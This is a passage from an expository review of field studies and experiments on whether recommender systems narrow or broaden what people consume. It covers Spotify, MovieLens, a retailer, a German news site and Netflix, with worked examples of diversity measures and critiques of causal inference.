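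"Programmed" listening also includes playlists made by Spotify's editors. *Follow the guides* (2021) separates editorial from algorithmic recommendations in another set of streaming histories and finds that the two can have opposite effects on diversity, depending on the type of listener. It also compares these histories with French radio, where stations usually repeated songs more than listeners did but often played more songs by less popular artists. A listener who switched from radio to streaming might therefore hear less repetition but also fewer obscure artists.

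### What changed when people took up streaming

Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg (2018), in *Changing Their Tune*, studied a bigger change, from owning music to streaming it. They used a service that logs what its members play on more than 100 devices and programs, so they could see people's listening before and after they joined Spotify. The histories ran from January 2013 to August 2015 and included 507 people who took up Spotify during the last 62 weeks and 1,471 who never did.

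The two groups differed from the start. Artists in their region's top 100 made up 24% of the later adopters' listening and 15% of the others'. New music made up 16% of the later adopters' listening and 22% of the others'. A simple comparison of the groups would have mixed these differences with the effect of streaming.

Datta and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a similar person who had not joined Spotify. They estimated each person's probability of joining from age, sex, region and 12 weeks of past listening, and paired people with similar probabilities whose records covered the same period. This left 448 pairs.

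They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters. Suppose an adopter goes from 30 artists a week to 42, while the matched non-adopter goes from 30 to 33 over the same period. The estimated effect is 12 − 3 = 9 more artists a week. The table shows the actual estimates.

| Weekly measure | First two weeks | Up to week 24 | Week 25 onwards |
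|---|---|---|---|
| Songs played | +132% | +63% | +49% |
| Different artists | +62% | +31% | +32% |
| Different genres | +43% | +23% | +22% |
| Artists new to the listener, as a share of artists heard (15% before) | +14 points | +4.5 points | +3.2 points |
| Top-100 artists, as a share of artists heard (17% before) | −2.8 points | −1.5 points | −1.2 points |
| HHI of the listener's artists (0.20 before) | −0.062 | −0.032 | −0.035 |

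The initial burst of exploration faded, but half a year later people were still listening to roughly a third more artists. A two-week study would have found an effect almost twice as large. Some of the increase comes from people playing more songs, which usually means hearing more artists. The fall in the share of top-100 artists is harder to explain this way, although it was only marginally significant by week 25.

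Listeners also replayed a smaller share of the new artists they discovered. Before Spotify, they played about 60% of new artists more than once in the week they discovered them, and in the long run this fell by 4 percentage points. But a listener's favourite new song got more plays, relative to their favourite song overall, than before Spotify. Both changes would be expected when trying new music costs little, because people try more music they don't like and also find a few songs they like more.

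These results provide little evidence about recommendation. Both iTunes and Spotify offered around 30 million songs, so the main change was that an extra song no longer cost anything. Spotify launched Discover Weekly, its personalised playlist of unfamiliar music, on July 20, 2015, less than two weeks before the data ended. The logging service also recommended music to its members, so people who never took up Spotify still received recommendations.

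Wider listening can make people look more alike even if nobody steers them. Suppose two people each pick 10 artists at random from 100. On average they share one, for a Jaccard similarity of about 1/19, or 0.05. If each picks 20, they share four on average, and the similarity rises to about 4/36, or 0.11. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) separates this effect from real convergence. Taking up Spotify increased how many things people listened to, which raised their expected similarity. After adjustment for that increase, they became less alike, and the difference grew over time. At least in this case, people listened more widely without the homogenisation that the diversity paradox would predict.

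### The people who follow recommendations

MovieLens users chose for themselves whether to follow recommendations, so self-selection could explain the whole difference between followers and ignorers. For example, there might be two kinds of viewer, restless ones whose range of films shrinks by 2% over the period and settled ones whose range shrinks by 10%, whether or not they follow recommendations. If 60% of followers are restless, their range shrinks by 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2% on average. If only 20% of ignorers are restless, theirs shrinks by 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%. Following recommendations would then appear to protect against narrowing even though it had no effect.

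Nguyen's dissertation, *Enhancing User Experience With Recommender Systems Beyond Prediction Accuracies* (2016), found that people with different personalities want different amounts of diversity from recommendations. It also reports that MovieLens users who followed recommendations received more diverse ones than users who ignored them. The followers may have received more diverse recommendations because they had watched a wider range of films, or they may have started following recommendations because their lists were more interesting.

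On Spotify, self-selection could work in the opposite direction. Anderson and colleagues ran a one-week experiment with 540,000 free users on Spotify's playlists of music from particular decades. Ranking songs by similarity to a person's past listening, instead of by popularity, increased plays by 26% among people with narrow tastes and 10% among people with wide tastes. If such recommendations suit people with narrow tastes better, those people may use them more. Heavy users would then have narrower tastes than other people even if the recommendations hadn't changed anyone's tastes.

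Anderson and colleagues partly avoid this by comparing two kinds of listening by the same person, which removes any trait that affects both equally. The comparison does not remove differences between what people want when they search and when they play a station. The study's finding about people whose listening became more diverse has a similar weakness. Someone who becomes interested in jazz may start building jazz playlists and so listen less to programmed music. The wider taste would then have caused the shift away from programmed music, but the data would look the same if the reverse were true.

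The matching that Datta and colleagues used removes much more. After matching, adopters and non-adopters were similar in age, past listening, and taste for hits and new music. Comparing how listening changed within each pair also cancels any fixed difference that remains between the two people, and anything that affects everyone in a given week, such as Christmas songs.

But matching cannot account for other changes in a person's life at the time of adoption. A student might start university, make friends with different tastes and join Spotify because they all use it. The friends may be responsible for much of the new variety, but the method would attribute all of it to Spotify. The matching is especially weak here because it relies on the 12 weeks before the end of May 2014, even for people who adopted many months later, so it does not account for anything that changed their tastes in between.

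As a check, the researchers pretended that each person had adopted Spotify halfway through the period before they actually did. They found no effect on any of their 22 measures, so the adopters were probably not already diverging from their matches. They also compared early adopters with later ones, to address the possibility that adopters are a different sort of person. Neither check explains why someone joined in a particular week, so neither would detect the effect of something else that changed at the same time, such as a student making new friends.

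Age also makes longer records harder to interpret. Anderson and colleagues found that subscribers aged 45 and over had less diverse organic listening than those aged 18 to 24, but more diverse programmed listening. If people's own choices tend to narrow as they get older, a ten-year record would show narrowing under almost any recommender. But the study compared different people at one time, so the finding could also reflect a difference between generations. Comparing followers with ignorers cancels the effect of age only if the two groups are similar in age and their tastes change at about the same rate. The adopters in Datta and colleagues' study were 22 on average, an age when tastes may still be changing quickly.

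Random assignment deals with all these problems because chance makes the groups similar in age, curiosity and everything else, whether or not anyone has measured it. In Spotify's randomised podcast trial, for example, Holtz and colleagues could attribute the narrower listening to the recommendations. The observational records usually cover a longer period than such trials. Datta and colleagues' estimates, for example, extend from week 25 onwards, and few companies would withhold a useful feature from customers for that long to run a trial.

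### Recommenders that no longer exist

MovieLens and Spotify have since replaced or heavily changed the systems behind these records. The MovieLens users in the 2014 paper got recommendations from a collaborative filter. Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues describe a later version of the site that lets people choose among several algorithms. Most of Datta and colleagues' data predate Spotify's main personalised playlists, and the programmed listening that Anderson and colleagues measured in 2019 came from systems much older than GLIDE.

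Some findings probably depend little on the algorithm. People could still settle into familiar songs and films on their own, and they should still explore more when an extra one costs nothing. The gap between organic and programmed listening is a much less reliable guide to LLM-driven recommendation, because a model like GLIDE could shrink or widen the gap depending on how Spotify trains and instructs it. Spotify could find out which by repeating the 2019 comparison on its current logs, ideally with a group of listeners randomly chosen to stay on the older recommender.

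## Spotify's podcast experiment and other field trials

In spring 2019, Spotify ran a randomised trial that avoids the self-selection in these records. Holtz and colleagues analysed the results for 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the service. From April 18 to May 2, each of them had a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. Chance decided which ten podcasts filled it:

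- For 405,401 people, a neural network picked the podcasts that it predicted they would follow, based on their music listening and demographic details.
- The other 447,536 saw the podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age band and country.

Spotify made both kinds of list before the trial and did not update them. It also hid the row once someone had streamed or followed any podcast, so the trial mainly tested how people choose their first one.

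### More listeners, narrower listening

Personalisation led more people to try podcasts. About 4.8% of the comparison group streamed at least one, compared with 6.5% of the personalised group, which also had 28.90% more streams per user.

Holtz and colleagues measured individual diversity as the entropy of each person's listening across Spotify's thirteen podcast categories. When a show had several category tags, they split each stream equally among them. Someone who streams only *World's Best Parents*, which has four tags (comedy, educational, kids and family, and stories), therefore has an entropy of 2 bits, while someone who streams only *Trial By Stone*, which is tagged only as arts and entertainment, has an entropy of 0.

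Among people who streamed a podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower in the personalised group, at 0.79 bits instead of 0.89. At the same time, listeners became less like one another. To measure this, the researchers compared each listener's category shares, Γⱼ, with the average shares of all n listeners in the group, Γ̄:

Diversity across listeners = (1/n) Σⱼ [1 − cos(Γⱼ, Γ̄)]²

This score rose by 5.96%, from 0.710 to 0.753.

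Both changes can happen even if each person streams only one show. Suppose two people stream the same popular show, tagged as both comedy and true crime. Each person's entropy is 1 bit, and the score across listeners is 0 because both people match the average exactly. With personal recommendations, one streams a show tagged only as comedy and the other streams a show tagged only as true crime. Each person's entropy drops to 0, and the score across listeners rises to about 0.09.

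Entropy in the example fell only because the new shows had fewer tags, which is a weakness of the measure. Listeners in the comparison group averaged only about 1.6 streams each, so the number of tags per show probably matters a great deal. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the fall they measured is explained by tag counts.

Another difficulty is that the personalised list attracted extra listeners, who may already have had narrower tastes. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast with either list, using age, gender and account age to judge who those people were. Entropy in this group fell by 11.29%, almost the same as in the simple comparison. But these three traits explain less than 1% of the variation in who streamed a podcast, so adjusting for them could hardly have changed the result.

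Listening spread across more shows with personal recommendations, and this finding does not depend on tags. Among the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts in each group, the Gini coefficient was 0.642 with personal recommendations and 0.692 with popular ones.

### Listening elsewhere in the app

The trial changed one row of the home screen, but it also affected listening elsewhere in the app, such as in search and the user's library. Streams from outside the home screen rose by 10.47%, compared with 55.75% for streams from the home screen. Among people who streamed podcasts from outside the home screen, the entropy of that listening was 3.31% lower in the personalised group, compared with 17.70% lower on the home screen. The difference between listeners grew on the home screen but showed no significant change elsewhere.

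Holtz and colleagues take this as evidence that recommendations can change what people look for on their own. But some of the effect may come from people who found a show in the row, followed it, and later played it from their library. Spotify would log that as listening elsewhere, even though the recommendation had led them to the show. The share of people who followed a podcast rose by about 0.8 percentage points, and the share who streamed one from outside the home screen rose by only 0.4 points, so this route could account for all the extra listeners there. A better test of whether tastes had changed would exclude the recommended shows and look at what else people searched for.

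### Why the effects faded

The researchers tracked both groups until July 17, eleven weeks after the trial ended. The differences between the groups in amount of listening, individual diversity and diversity across listeners all shrank quickly, and some disappeared. Holtz and colleagues conclude that people return to their usual listening when personal recommendations stop, which would let a company reverse an unwanted effect by changing its system.

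The fading is evidence against the fear that a brief push from a recommender permanently changes habits, but most of those eleven weeks were not a clean test. Spotify removed the row, then in late May gave everyone the personalised version in a less prominent position, so from then on both groups received the same kind of recommendations. If the comparison group's entropy had then fallen from 0.89 bits to 0.79, the gap would have closed without anyone in the personalised group regaining a wider range. Only the first three weeks or so show what happened without the row, and by mid-May Spotify had started another experiment on how prominently to display podcasts.

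An effect's fading after recommendations stop also provides little evidence about people whose recommendations continue, as they normally do on a streaming service. A recommender could narrow someone's listening for ten years even if their range would recover within weeks of switching it off.

The trial had no feedback loop because the lists were fixed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) criticise evaluations that treat a platform's interventions as static nudges, because live recommenders learn from the behaviour that follows. In their experiment on a short-video platform, sleep reminders meant to reduce late-night use increased late-night engagement by 14.75%.

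The participants were also new to podcasts on Spotify, so the model could use only their music listening and demographic details. After three years of podcast listening, a recommender could match someone's habits much more closely, but the listener would have had time to get bored. Spotify already kept some users out of its home-screen experiments as a "long-term hold out" group, but the study did not include them.

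### A shop where sales became more concentrated

An earlier trial seemed to find the opposite. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) covers 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer over two weeks in August 2013. Most users saw no recommendations. A randomly chosen tenth saw a panel based on which products people had viewed together, and another tenth saw one based on which products people had bought together. The retailer retrained the collaborative filters behind both panels every three days.

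Both filters made sales more concentrated, and the one based on purchases had the larger effect. The purchase-based filter raised the Gini coefficient for purchases from 0.846 to 0.902 in the department for films, music and books, from 0.677 to 0.801 in home and pets, and from 0.714 to 0.806 in toys. Because sales to a small group of buyers tend to look more concentrated, the researchers repeatedly drew samples of equal size from the groups.

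Individual diversity showed no consistent change across departments, although it rose significantly for films. This is weak evidence that each shopper's range held steady, because the measure could hardly detect a change. Lee and Hosanagar computed each person's Gini coefficient over all 963 of the shop's subcategories. Someone who buys one product scores 0.9990, and someone who buys equally from two subcategories scores 0.9979. Most buyers bought only one item, so the groups' averages differed only in the fifth decimal place.

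A map of which subcategories shoppers bought from together gives better evidence. With the purchase-based filter, the five best-selling subcategories' share of sales rose from 10.0% to 14.5%. Shoppers also bought from each of the five together with more of the other subcategories, 51.8 on average instead of 36.2. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that people explored more but that similar people explored the same things. Some of the new links between subcategories may just reflect people buying more, since purchases per buyer rose by 5%, and by 35% for films.

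Less popular products sold more than before, even as their market share fell. Suppose a niche film's sales rise from 10 copies to 11 while a hit's rise from 100 to 130. The niche film's share of their combined sales falls from 9.1% to 7.8%, but its maker still earns more. That increase in sales may matter more than the drop in share for the variety of films people make later.

### A news site where readers narrowed

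The longest of these trials ran for more than 20 weeks, from December 2017 to May 2018, on the homepage of a large German news site. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, compared an editor's choice of article for the fourth position, which was the same for every reader, with an algorithm's choice. The algorithm picked from the roughly 80 articles already on the homepage, based on each reader's past clicks and current reading trends, and updated its predictions daily.

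The algorithm increased clicks on the fourth position by about 4%. The editor got more clicks from readers with three or fewer earlier visits, but the algorithm got 18.5% more from those with about 50 earlier visits. The algorithm also made reading narrower. When it filled the fourth position, the HHI of a reader's clicks there across broad categories such as politics and sport was 6% higher. The effect was largest for readers who had already read narrowly before the trial. Only about 3% of the site's clicks went to the fourth position, so the effect on a reader's whole news diet could have been much smaller.

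The effect was larger among readers who visited more often. Claussen and colleagues present this as causal evidence that the algorithm draws people down a "rabbit hole", but the trial does not establish that, because it randomized who chose the article and not how often people visited. Frequent visitors may differ from occasional ones in many ways. The measure also makes narrowing hard to detect in people who rarely click. Someone with a single click has an HHI of 1 whoever chose the article, while the HHI of someone with 30 clicks can rise substantially as their reading narrows.

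The design also makes lasting changes hard to detect. The site chose between the editor and the algorithm separately for each session, so the same reader switched between them for months. This cancels out stable differences between people. But if the algorithm had gradually changed someone's interests, those interests would also have shaped their clicks in the editor's sessions, and the comparison would not have shown the change. The trial never compared people who had 20 weeks of personalisation with people who had none.

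For six days in January 2018, a programming error stopped the algorithm from receiving new data on individual readers. During that time, the articles it chose got 11% fewer clicks than the editor's choices, although readers with longer histories were less affected. Spotify's fixed lists may therefore understate how a recommender that keeps learning would affect engagement, but tastes in podcasts probably change more slowly than interest in the news.

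### Why the trials disagree

| | Podcasts (Holtz and colleagues) | Retail (Lee and Hosanagar) | News (Claussen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations based on | Music history and demographics | What people viewed or bought together | The reader's own clicks and current trends |
| Compared with | Popular podcasts for the person's demographic group | No recommendations | An editor's choice |
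| Individual diversity | Entropy down 11.51% among listeners | No consistent change, but a rise for films | HHI up 6% for one position, so less diverse |
| Spread across products | More even | More concentrated | Not reported |

The retailer and Spotify trials probably conflict on how consumption spread across products mainly because they used different comparison groups. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, a collaborative filter concentrated sales more than having no recommendations did, but less than a best-seller list did. The retailer compared its filters with no recommendations, while Spotify compared personal recommendations with something close to a best-seller list, so both results fit the simulation.

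Holtz and colleagues suggest that different measures may also explain the disagreement, because they looked mainly at categories while earlier research usually looked at sales of individual products. That cannot be the whole explanation, because their own calculation for individual podcasts also shows a more even spread, and Lee and Hosanagar found greater concentration for both products and subcategories. The choice of measure matters more for individual diversity, where the podcast study's entropy depends on tags and the retail study's Gini coefficient barely changes.

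The algorithms also had different effects on individuals because they selected items by different criteria. A filter based on joint purchases often recommends products that are used together. A shopper looking at a tent might see a sleeping bag or a camping stove, and buying either adds a subcategory to the basket. The news algorithm first chose the category that the reader was most likely to click on and then an article within it, which helps explain why clicks became concentrated in fewer categories. When it had little data on a reader and relied on general trends, it had little effect on diversity.

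The type of product probably matters too. Few people who have just bought a toaster want another, so a shop has good reason to recommend something else. Someone who has just enjoyed a football article or a true-crime podcast may want another, and a system optimised for the next click will tend to offer one. Films, songs and short videos are more like podcasts than toasters in this respect, so the narrowing on Spotify is more relevant to them than the retailer's overall result. The trials cannot separate this explanation from the others, because the product, the algorithm and the comparison all differed between them. A trial on a single service could separate them by randomly assigning users to no recommendations, a list of popular items or one of several personalised systems.

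### Engagement and diversity

Holtz and colleagues describe an "engagement-diversity trade-off", in which a system designed only to increase consumption also narrows what each person consumes. Their estimates suggest that all the extra listening came from people who would not otherwise have streamed a podcast, for whom even one podcast in one category was an addition, and that people who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer podcasts, from a narrower range of categories.

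The trade-off could also hurt the company. If wide listening really makes subscribers more likely to stay, as Anderson and colleagues' figures tentatively suggest, a gain in streams this month could lead to fewer subscriptions later. The trade-off is not inevitable, since purchases rose in the retail trial without a consistent loss of individual diversity, although the whole market became more concentrated. The conflict took another form with Kuaishou's LLM-style recommender, where likes rose but views of new videos fell.

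*The Effects of Diversity in Algorithmic Recommendations on Digital Content Consumption* (Chen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more varied video recommendations would broaden what people watched on a large music-streaming platform. Random groups of users received either the standard recommendations or a deliberately more varied set. Overall, the varied set did not broaden what people watched, and it slightly reduced the number of days on which they clicked on anything.

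But among active users, who account for most viewing on the platform, the diversity of what they watched rose by 0.55% for every 1% increase in the diversity of their recommendations, and they watched as much as before. The gain accompanied more accurate predictions of what they liked. This suggests that people accept unfamiliar videos when the platform has enough data on them to choose good ones. If so, it may be hardest to broaden what newcomers consume, including those in Spotify's podcast trial, because the recommender has so little data on them.

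## Netflix's tests of better recommendations

The trials at Spotify, the Canadian retailer and the German news site compared personal recommendations with a popularity list, an editor's choice or nothing. Netflix has worked on personal recommendations for two decades, so its researchers have studied what happens when an already personal recommender improves. They used a large experiment and a statistical model of viewers' choices, and both suggest that improvement spreads viewing over more titles.

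### Sixty days with a frozen recommender

For 60 days between February and April 2025, Netflix froze the recommender for one group of subscribers and gave another group every improvement as it came out. This design, called a holdback experiment, measures the combined effect of many small changes. Aridor and colleagues analysed the results for 8,559,252 subscribers.

The changes were routine. Engineers altered the design and training of the ranking models, adjusted how much weight training gives to signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, built separate rankers for particular parts of the app, and updated the data the models learn from. No change was meant to promote titles at any particular level of popularity.

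| Measure | Change with the improved recommender |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations (HHI) | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays (HHI) | −1.2% |
| Different titles played per subscriber | +1.2% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

These effects are small. Someone who normally watches two hours a day would watch about 27 minutes more over the 60 days. Among people who would otherwise have played 20 titles, about one in four would play an extra one. If viewing was as concentrated as it would be with 200 equally popular titles, a 1.2% fall in the HHI would make it as concentrated as it would be with about 202.

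To find out which titles gained, the researchers ranked them by plays in the two groups combined. They called the top 5% superstars, the next 45% the middle tail and the bottom half the long tail. In a catalogue of 7,000 titles, roughly the size of the American one, the middle tail would run from the 351st most-played title to the 3,500th. Both recommendations and plays moved from the superstars to the middle tail, and the most-played titles lost the most. The long tail hardly changed.

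The concentration of plays fell only about a fifth as much as that of recommendations, probably because people also search for hits and continue series they have already started. The new recommendations were appealing as well as varied, since people played something on 0.47% more of their visits and the share of first plays in a session that came from recommendations rose by 0.5%.

It is less clear that people liked the new titles more. Subscribers with the improved recommender watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, for shorter ones) and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. But a slightly smaller share of the titles they started reached either mark. In both groups, the more titles people played, the less well the later ones suited them, so anything that gets people to start more titles tends to lower the average. The researchers tried to adjust for this but could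 not tell whether the newly played titles were better or worse matches than the ones they replaced.

### Why mid-sized titles gained

Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model of three titles: a hit, a mid-sized title and a niche one. Each viewer would enjoy one of the three most, and the recommender suggests one. It suggests the hit unless it recognises that the viewer would prefer the mid-sized or niche title. A better recommender recognises more of the viewers who would prefer those two titles.

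Suppose a recommender has 1,000 viewers, and an upgrade lets it recognise 70% of the fans of mid-sized titles, up from 60%, and 12% of the fans of niche titles, up from 10%.

| Title | Viewers who would enjoy it most | Recommended to, before | Recommended to, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 500 | 775 | 737 |
| Mid-sized | 350 | 210 | 245 |
| Niche | 150 | 15 | 18 |

The hit loses 38 recommendations, and 35 of them go to the mid-sized title. The HHI of recommendations falls from about 0.64 to 0.60, although nobody's tastes have changed. Viewing also rises, because some of the people wrongly offered the hit would have watched nothing.

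A second version of the model explains why the upgrade helps the mid-sized title most. The recommender gives each title j a score for each viewer i:

score = μⱼ + wⱼ ηᵢⱼ, where wⱼ = αⱼσ² / (1 + αⱼσ²)

Here μⱼ is the title's general popularity, and ηᵢⱼ is a noisy estimate of how much more than average this viewer would like it. The estimate's precision, αⱼ, increases with the quality of the technology and the amount of data on the title. The variance σ² describes how much tastes differ. When a title has little data, wⱼ is close to 0 and the score depends almost entirely on the title's popularity.

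In this example, σ² = 1 and popularity is 1 for the hit, 0.5 for the mid-sized title and 0 for the niche one. Ann has an estimate of 0.8 for the mid-sized title, and Ben has an estimate of 2 for the niche title. Both have average taste for the hit, so it scores 1 for each of them.

- The precision for the mid-sized title is 1, so w is 0.5 and its score for Ann is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The recommender suggests the hit.
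- The precision for the niche title is only 0.1, so w is about 0.09 and its score for Ben is about 0.18. He gets the hit as well.

Now an upgrade doubles both precisions. The mid-sized title's score for Ann rises to about 1.03, so she gets it. The niche title's score for Ben rises only to 0.33, so he still gets the hit, even though he may love the niche title far more than Ann loves the mid-sized one.

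This account is plausible, but the experiment does not test all of it. Aridor and colleagues assume from the start that mid-sized titles gain most, and in the version with noisy estimates this holds only for recommenders of intermediate quality. The model also correctly predicts the rise in viewing and in reliance on recommendations, which is a fairer test. However, some of the upgrades changed how much each signal counts in training, which could have moved recommendations away from hits without helping the system learn more from the same data. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it tested all the upgrades together.

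The model also predicts that improvements to a poor recommender mainly help it match people with hits, while later improvements help mid-sized titles. Once most fans of those titles have found them, further improvements should help niche titles. If this is right, the bottom half of the catalogue may eventually gain, but Netflix had not reached that stage in 2025.

### What older kinds of recommender would do

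Netflix cannot easily give millions of people a much worse service to see what happens. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* instead estimates a model from the choices of about two million American subscribers among roughly 7,000 titles over 35 days in February and March 2025. Each day, a viewer picks one title or none. The value of title j to viewer i on day t is:

u = Aᵢₜ · Bⱼ + βⱼ + ε

Bⱼ is a list of numbers that describes the title, and Aᵢₜ is a matching list that describes the viewer's current taste, which the model computes from their viewing history. Multiplying the lists measures how well the title fits that taste. The bonus βⱼ applies only if Netflix recommends the title, and its size depends on where the title appears on the page. The last term, ε, is chance. If vⱼ is the sum of the other terms, the probability of choosing title j is exp(vⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(vₖ)), where the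 sum covers all titles and the 1 represents watching nothing.

A viewer offered a hit at v = −1 and a niche film at v = −2 picks the hit 24% of the time, the niche film 9% and nothing 67%. Recommending the niche film with a bonus of 1 raises its probability to 21%. About 3 of the 12 added percentage points come from evenings when the viewer would have picked the hit, and 9 from evenings when they would have watched nothing. A recommendation can therefore change both how much people watch and how their viewing is spread across titles.

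The bonus is hard to measure because Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to want them anyway, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. The researchers compared people with similar histories and treated the remaining differences in what Netflix showed them as chance, partly because Netflix deliberately adds some randomness to learn about tastes. They got similar bonuses using data from a randomised experiment instead.

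That experiment also tested the model's predictions of where viewing would go. For five weeks, Netflix gave some kinds of title more prominence and others less, in eight groups of about a million people each. The comparison used diversion ratios. If a set of titles loses 100 plays and 20 of them go to a particular comedy, the diversion ratio for that comedy is 0.2. The predicted and actual ratios had a correlation of 0.86.

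The model was then run with three simpler recommenders in place of Netflix's. Engagement in the table is the chance that a person watches anything on a given day. The last column converts the HHI into the number of equally popular titles that would give the same concentration.

| Replacement | Engagement | HHI | Gini | Equivalent number of titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% | +2.6% |
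| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% | −30% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% | −27% |

Compared with matrix factorization, the current recommender seems to both increase viewing and spread it over more titles. The difference in concentration between the two recommenders is far larger than any in the 60-day experiment.

Viewing would be only slightly less concentrated than it is now if recommendations were random, with every title equally likely to be recommended. In the model, people can still search for hits, and a recommendation only improves a title's chances of being watched. Most of the concentration therefore seems to come from what people want to watch. But because random recommendations would make viewing less concentrated, these figures do not show that a recommender spreads viewing more evenly than having none.

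The comparison with matrix factorization needs some caution because the researchers used a basic, untuned version that Netflix never ran. In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), Guy Aridor, who worked on both studies, says only that older recommenders "maybe" had a clustering problem. The researchers also checked the model against modest changes in prominence, similar in size to those in Netflix's routine tests, but then used it to predict the effect of replacing the whole system. If the homepage were filled with random titles, people would probably stop trusting it, and engagement could fall by more than 16%.

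### Selection, exposure and targeting

The model can also separate the effect of a recommendation from what people would have watched anyway. For each title, the researchers compared the chance that someone who gets the recommendation watches it with the chance that an average viewer would watch it without one. They divided the difference into three parts.

| Part of the gap | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
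| Selection | The people Netflix picks were already more likely to watch | 51.3% |
| Targeting | They also respond more strongly to the recommendation than average | 41.9% |
| Exposure | A recommendation raises anyone's chance of watching | 6.8% |

This example uses invented numbers that give almost the same split. Of 1,000 average viewers, 1 would watch a film without a recommendation and 3 would watch it with one, so exposure adds 2. Of 1,000 people whom Netflix picks for the recommendation, 16 would watch the film without it and 30 would watch with it. The picked group with the recommendation therefore has 29 more viewers than the average group without one. Selection accounts for 15 of these (16 − 1). The recommendation adds the other 14 (30 − 16), of which 2 are the ordinary exposure effect and 12 come from targeting.

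Recommendation causes about half of the gap, and targeting accounts for about 86% of that half. Targeting helped moderately popular titles most, because almost everyone already knows the biggest hits and the smallest titles have too few likely fans to find. These results agree with the 60-day experiment, but the two studies are not independent, since five researchers worked on both and the data come from the same company in overlapping weeks.

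### Does recommendation drive 80% of viewing?

The distinction between selection and causation also matters for the best-known statistic about Netflix. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who both worked for Netflix, wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) that the recommender "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed" and that the other 20% came from search. Victoria University's *The hidden cost of 10 years of Netflix* attributes a figure of more than 80% to Justin Basilico, who directs Netflix's work on machine learning and recommendation.

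The 80% is the share of viewing that people reached through recommendations, including any they would have found without them. In the choice model, replacing every personal recommendation with a random one lowers the chance of watching anything by 16%. This is a different measure, and it compares personal recommendations with random ones rather than with none, but it suggests that people would find other ways to watch much of what they now reach through the recommender.

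The figure probably also includes a lot of viewing that people wouldn't normally call recommended. The 2015 paper divides all hours between recommendation and search, and counts the "Continue Watching" row as part of the recommender. Watching the ninth episode of a series from that row therefore counts as recommended viewing, even though the viewer already knows the series. The newer choice model does not count the row as a recommendation. Frey's *Netflix Recommends* examines how people choose films and series, and argues that they trust and use recommenders less than either enthusiasts or critics assume.

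Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also offered early evidence that personalisation spreads viewing. They defined an "effective catalog size", which runs from 1, when everyone watches one title, to the size of the whole catalogue, when all titles get equal viewing:

ECS = 2 Σ pᵢ i − 1

Here pᵢ is the share of hours that goes to the i-th most popular title. They reported that this number was roughly four times as large with personal rankings as without them.

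The fourfold difference is weak evidence of how many titles people watched, because the personalised figure adds up hours by position in each member's own list instead of by title. If two members watch the same film for two hours each, and it is first on one member's list and second on the other's, the hours divide equally between two positions and the formula gives an effective size of 2. If each member instead watches a different film from the top of their own list, the formula gives 1. The HHI in the 2025 experiment is much better evidence.

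### Titles, genres and viewers

Both recent studies count titles, so they do not show whether viewing also spread across genres, countries or languages. According to Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026), non-English titles made up more than a third of viewing, and South Korea, Japan and Spain were among the most-watched sources. The experiment did not measure whether the upgrades moved viewing towards or away from non-English titles.

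It did not measure homogenisation either. The Netflix results show a lower HHI and more titles per person, but both would also occur if everyone moved from watching only title A to watching A and B equally, and everyone's viewing would still be identical. It is reasonable to guess that more precise matching makes people's viewing less alike, but checking this would require comparing subscribers with one another.

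All the researchers behind the experiment worked for Netflix during the project, and most of those behind the choice model held a financial stake in the company. Outsiders cannot repeat either analysis without Netflix's records. A randomised result from 8.5 million people still counts as evidence, but Netflix has an interest in the conclusion that its recommender helps a broad catalogue, and it decides which of its experiments to publish.

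### From two months to several years

If each round of upgrades spreads viewing a little, many rounds might spread it a lot. Aridor and colleagues compare their 0.21% rise in days with a play to the 4% difference that the choice model estimates between matrix factorization and the current system. At 0.21% every 60 days, Netflix would have closed that gap in a little over three years. A similar calculation for the HHI, at 1.2% every 60 days, gives a little over four years. Netflix took about ten years. Earlier progress may have been slower, later upgrades may have replaced some of the gains from earlier ones, or the choice model may be wrong about the size of the gap. Whatever the reason, it would be unsafe to estimate the effect over a decade by multiplying a two-month result.

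Gains could fade as novelty wears off. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt warn that existing members may respond well to a changed recommender simply because it shows them titles they had not noticed. In the 2025 experiment, the weekly effects on viewing held steady or grew. That is reassuring, but upgrades kept arriving throughout the 60 days, so fresh gains could have hidden the fading of older ones.

Both groups also chose from the same catalogue and could hear about the same titles outside Netflix. Aridor told Kellogg Insight that a mid-sized title sometimes reaches enough of the right people for them to talk about it online, after which "it snowballs". He said this is very rare and hard to predict. When it happens, people on the frozen recommender hear about the title too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. It could also undo some of the spread of viewing across titles, because the mid-sized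 title becomes a hit. *KPop Demon Hunters* had only a small cinema release in June 2025 and grew through word of mouth while it was on Netflix. Netflix counted another 130 million views of it in the first half of 2026, making it the company's fourth most-watched film of that period.

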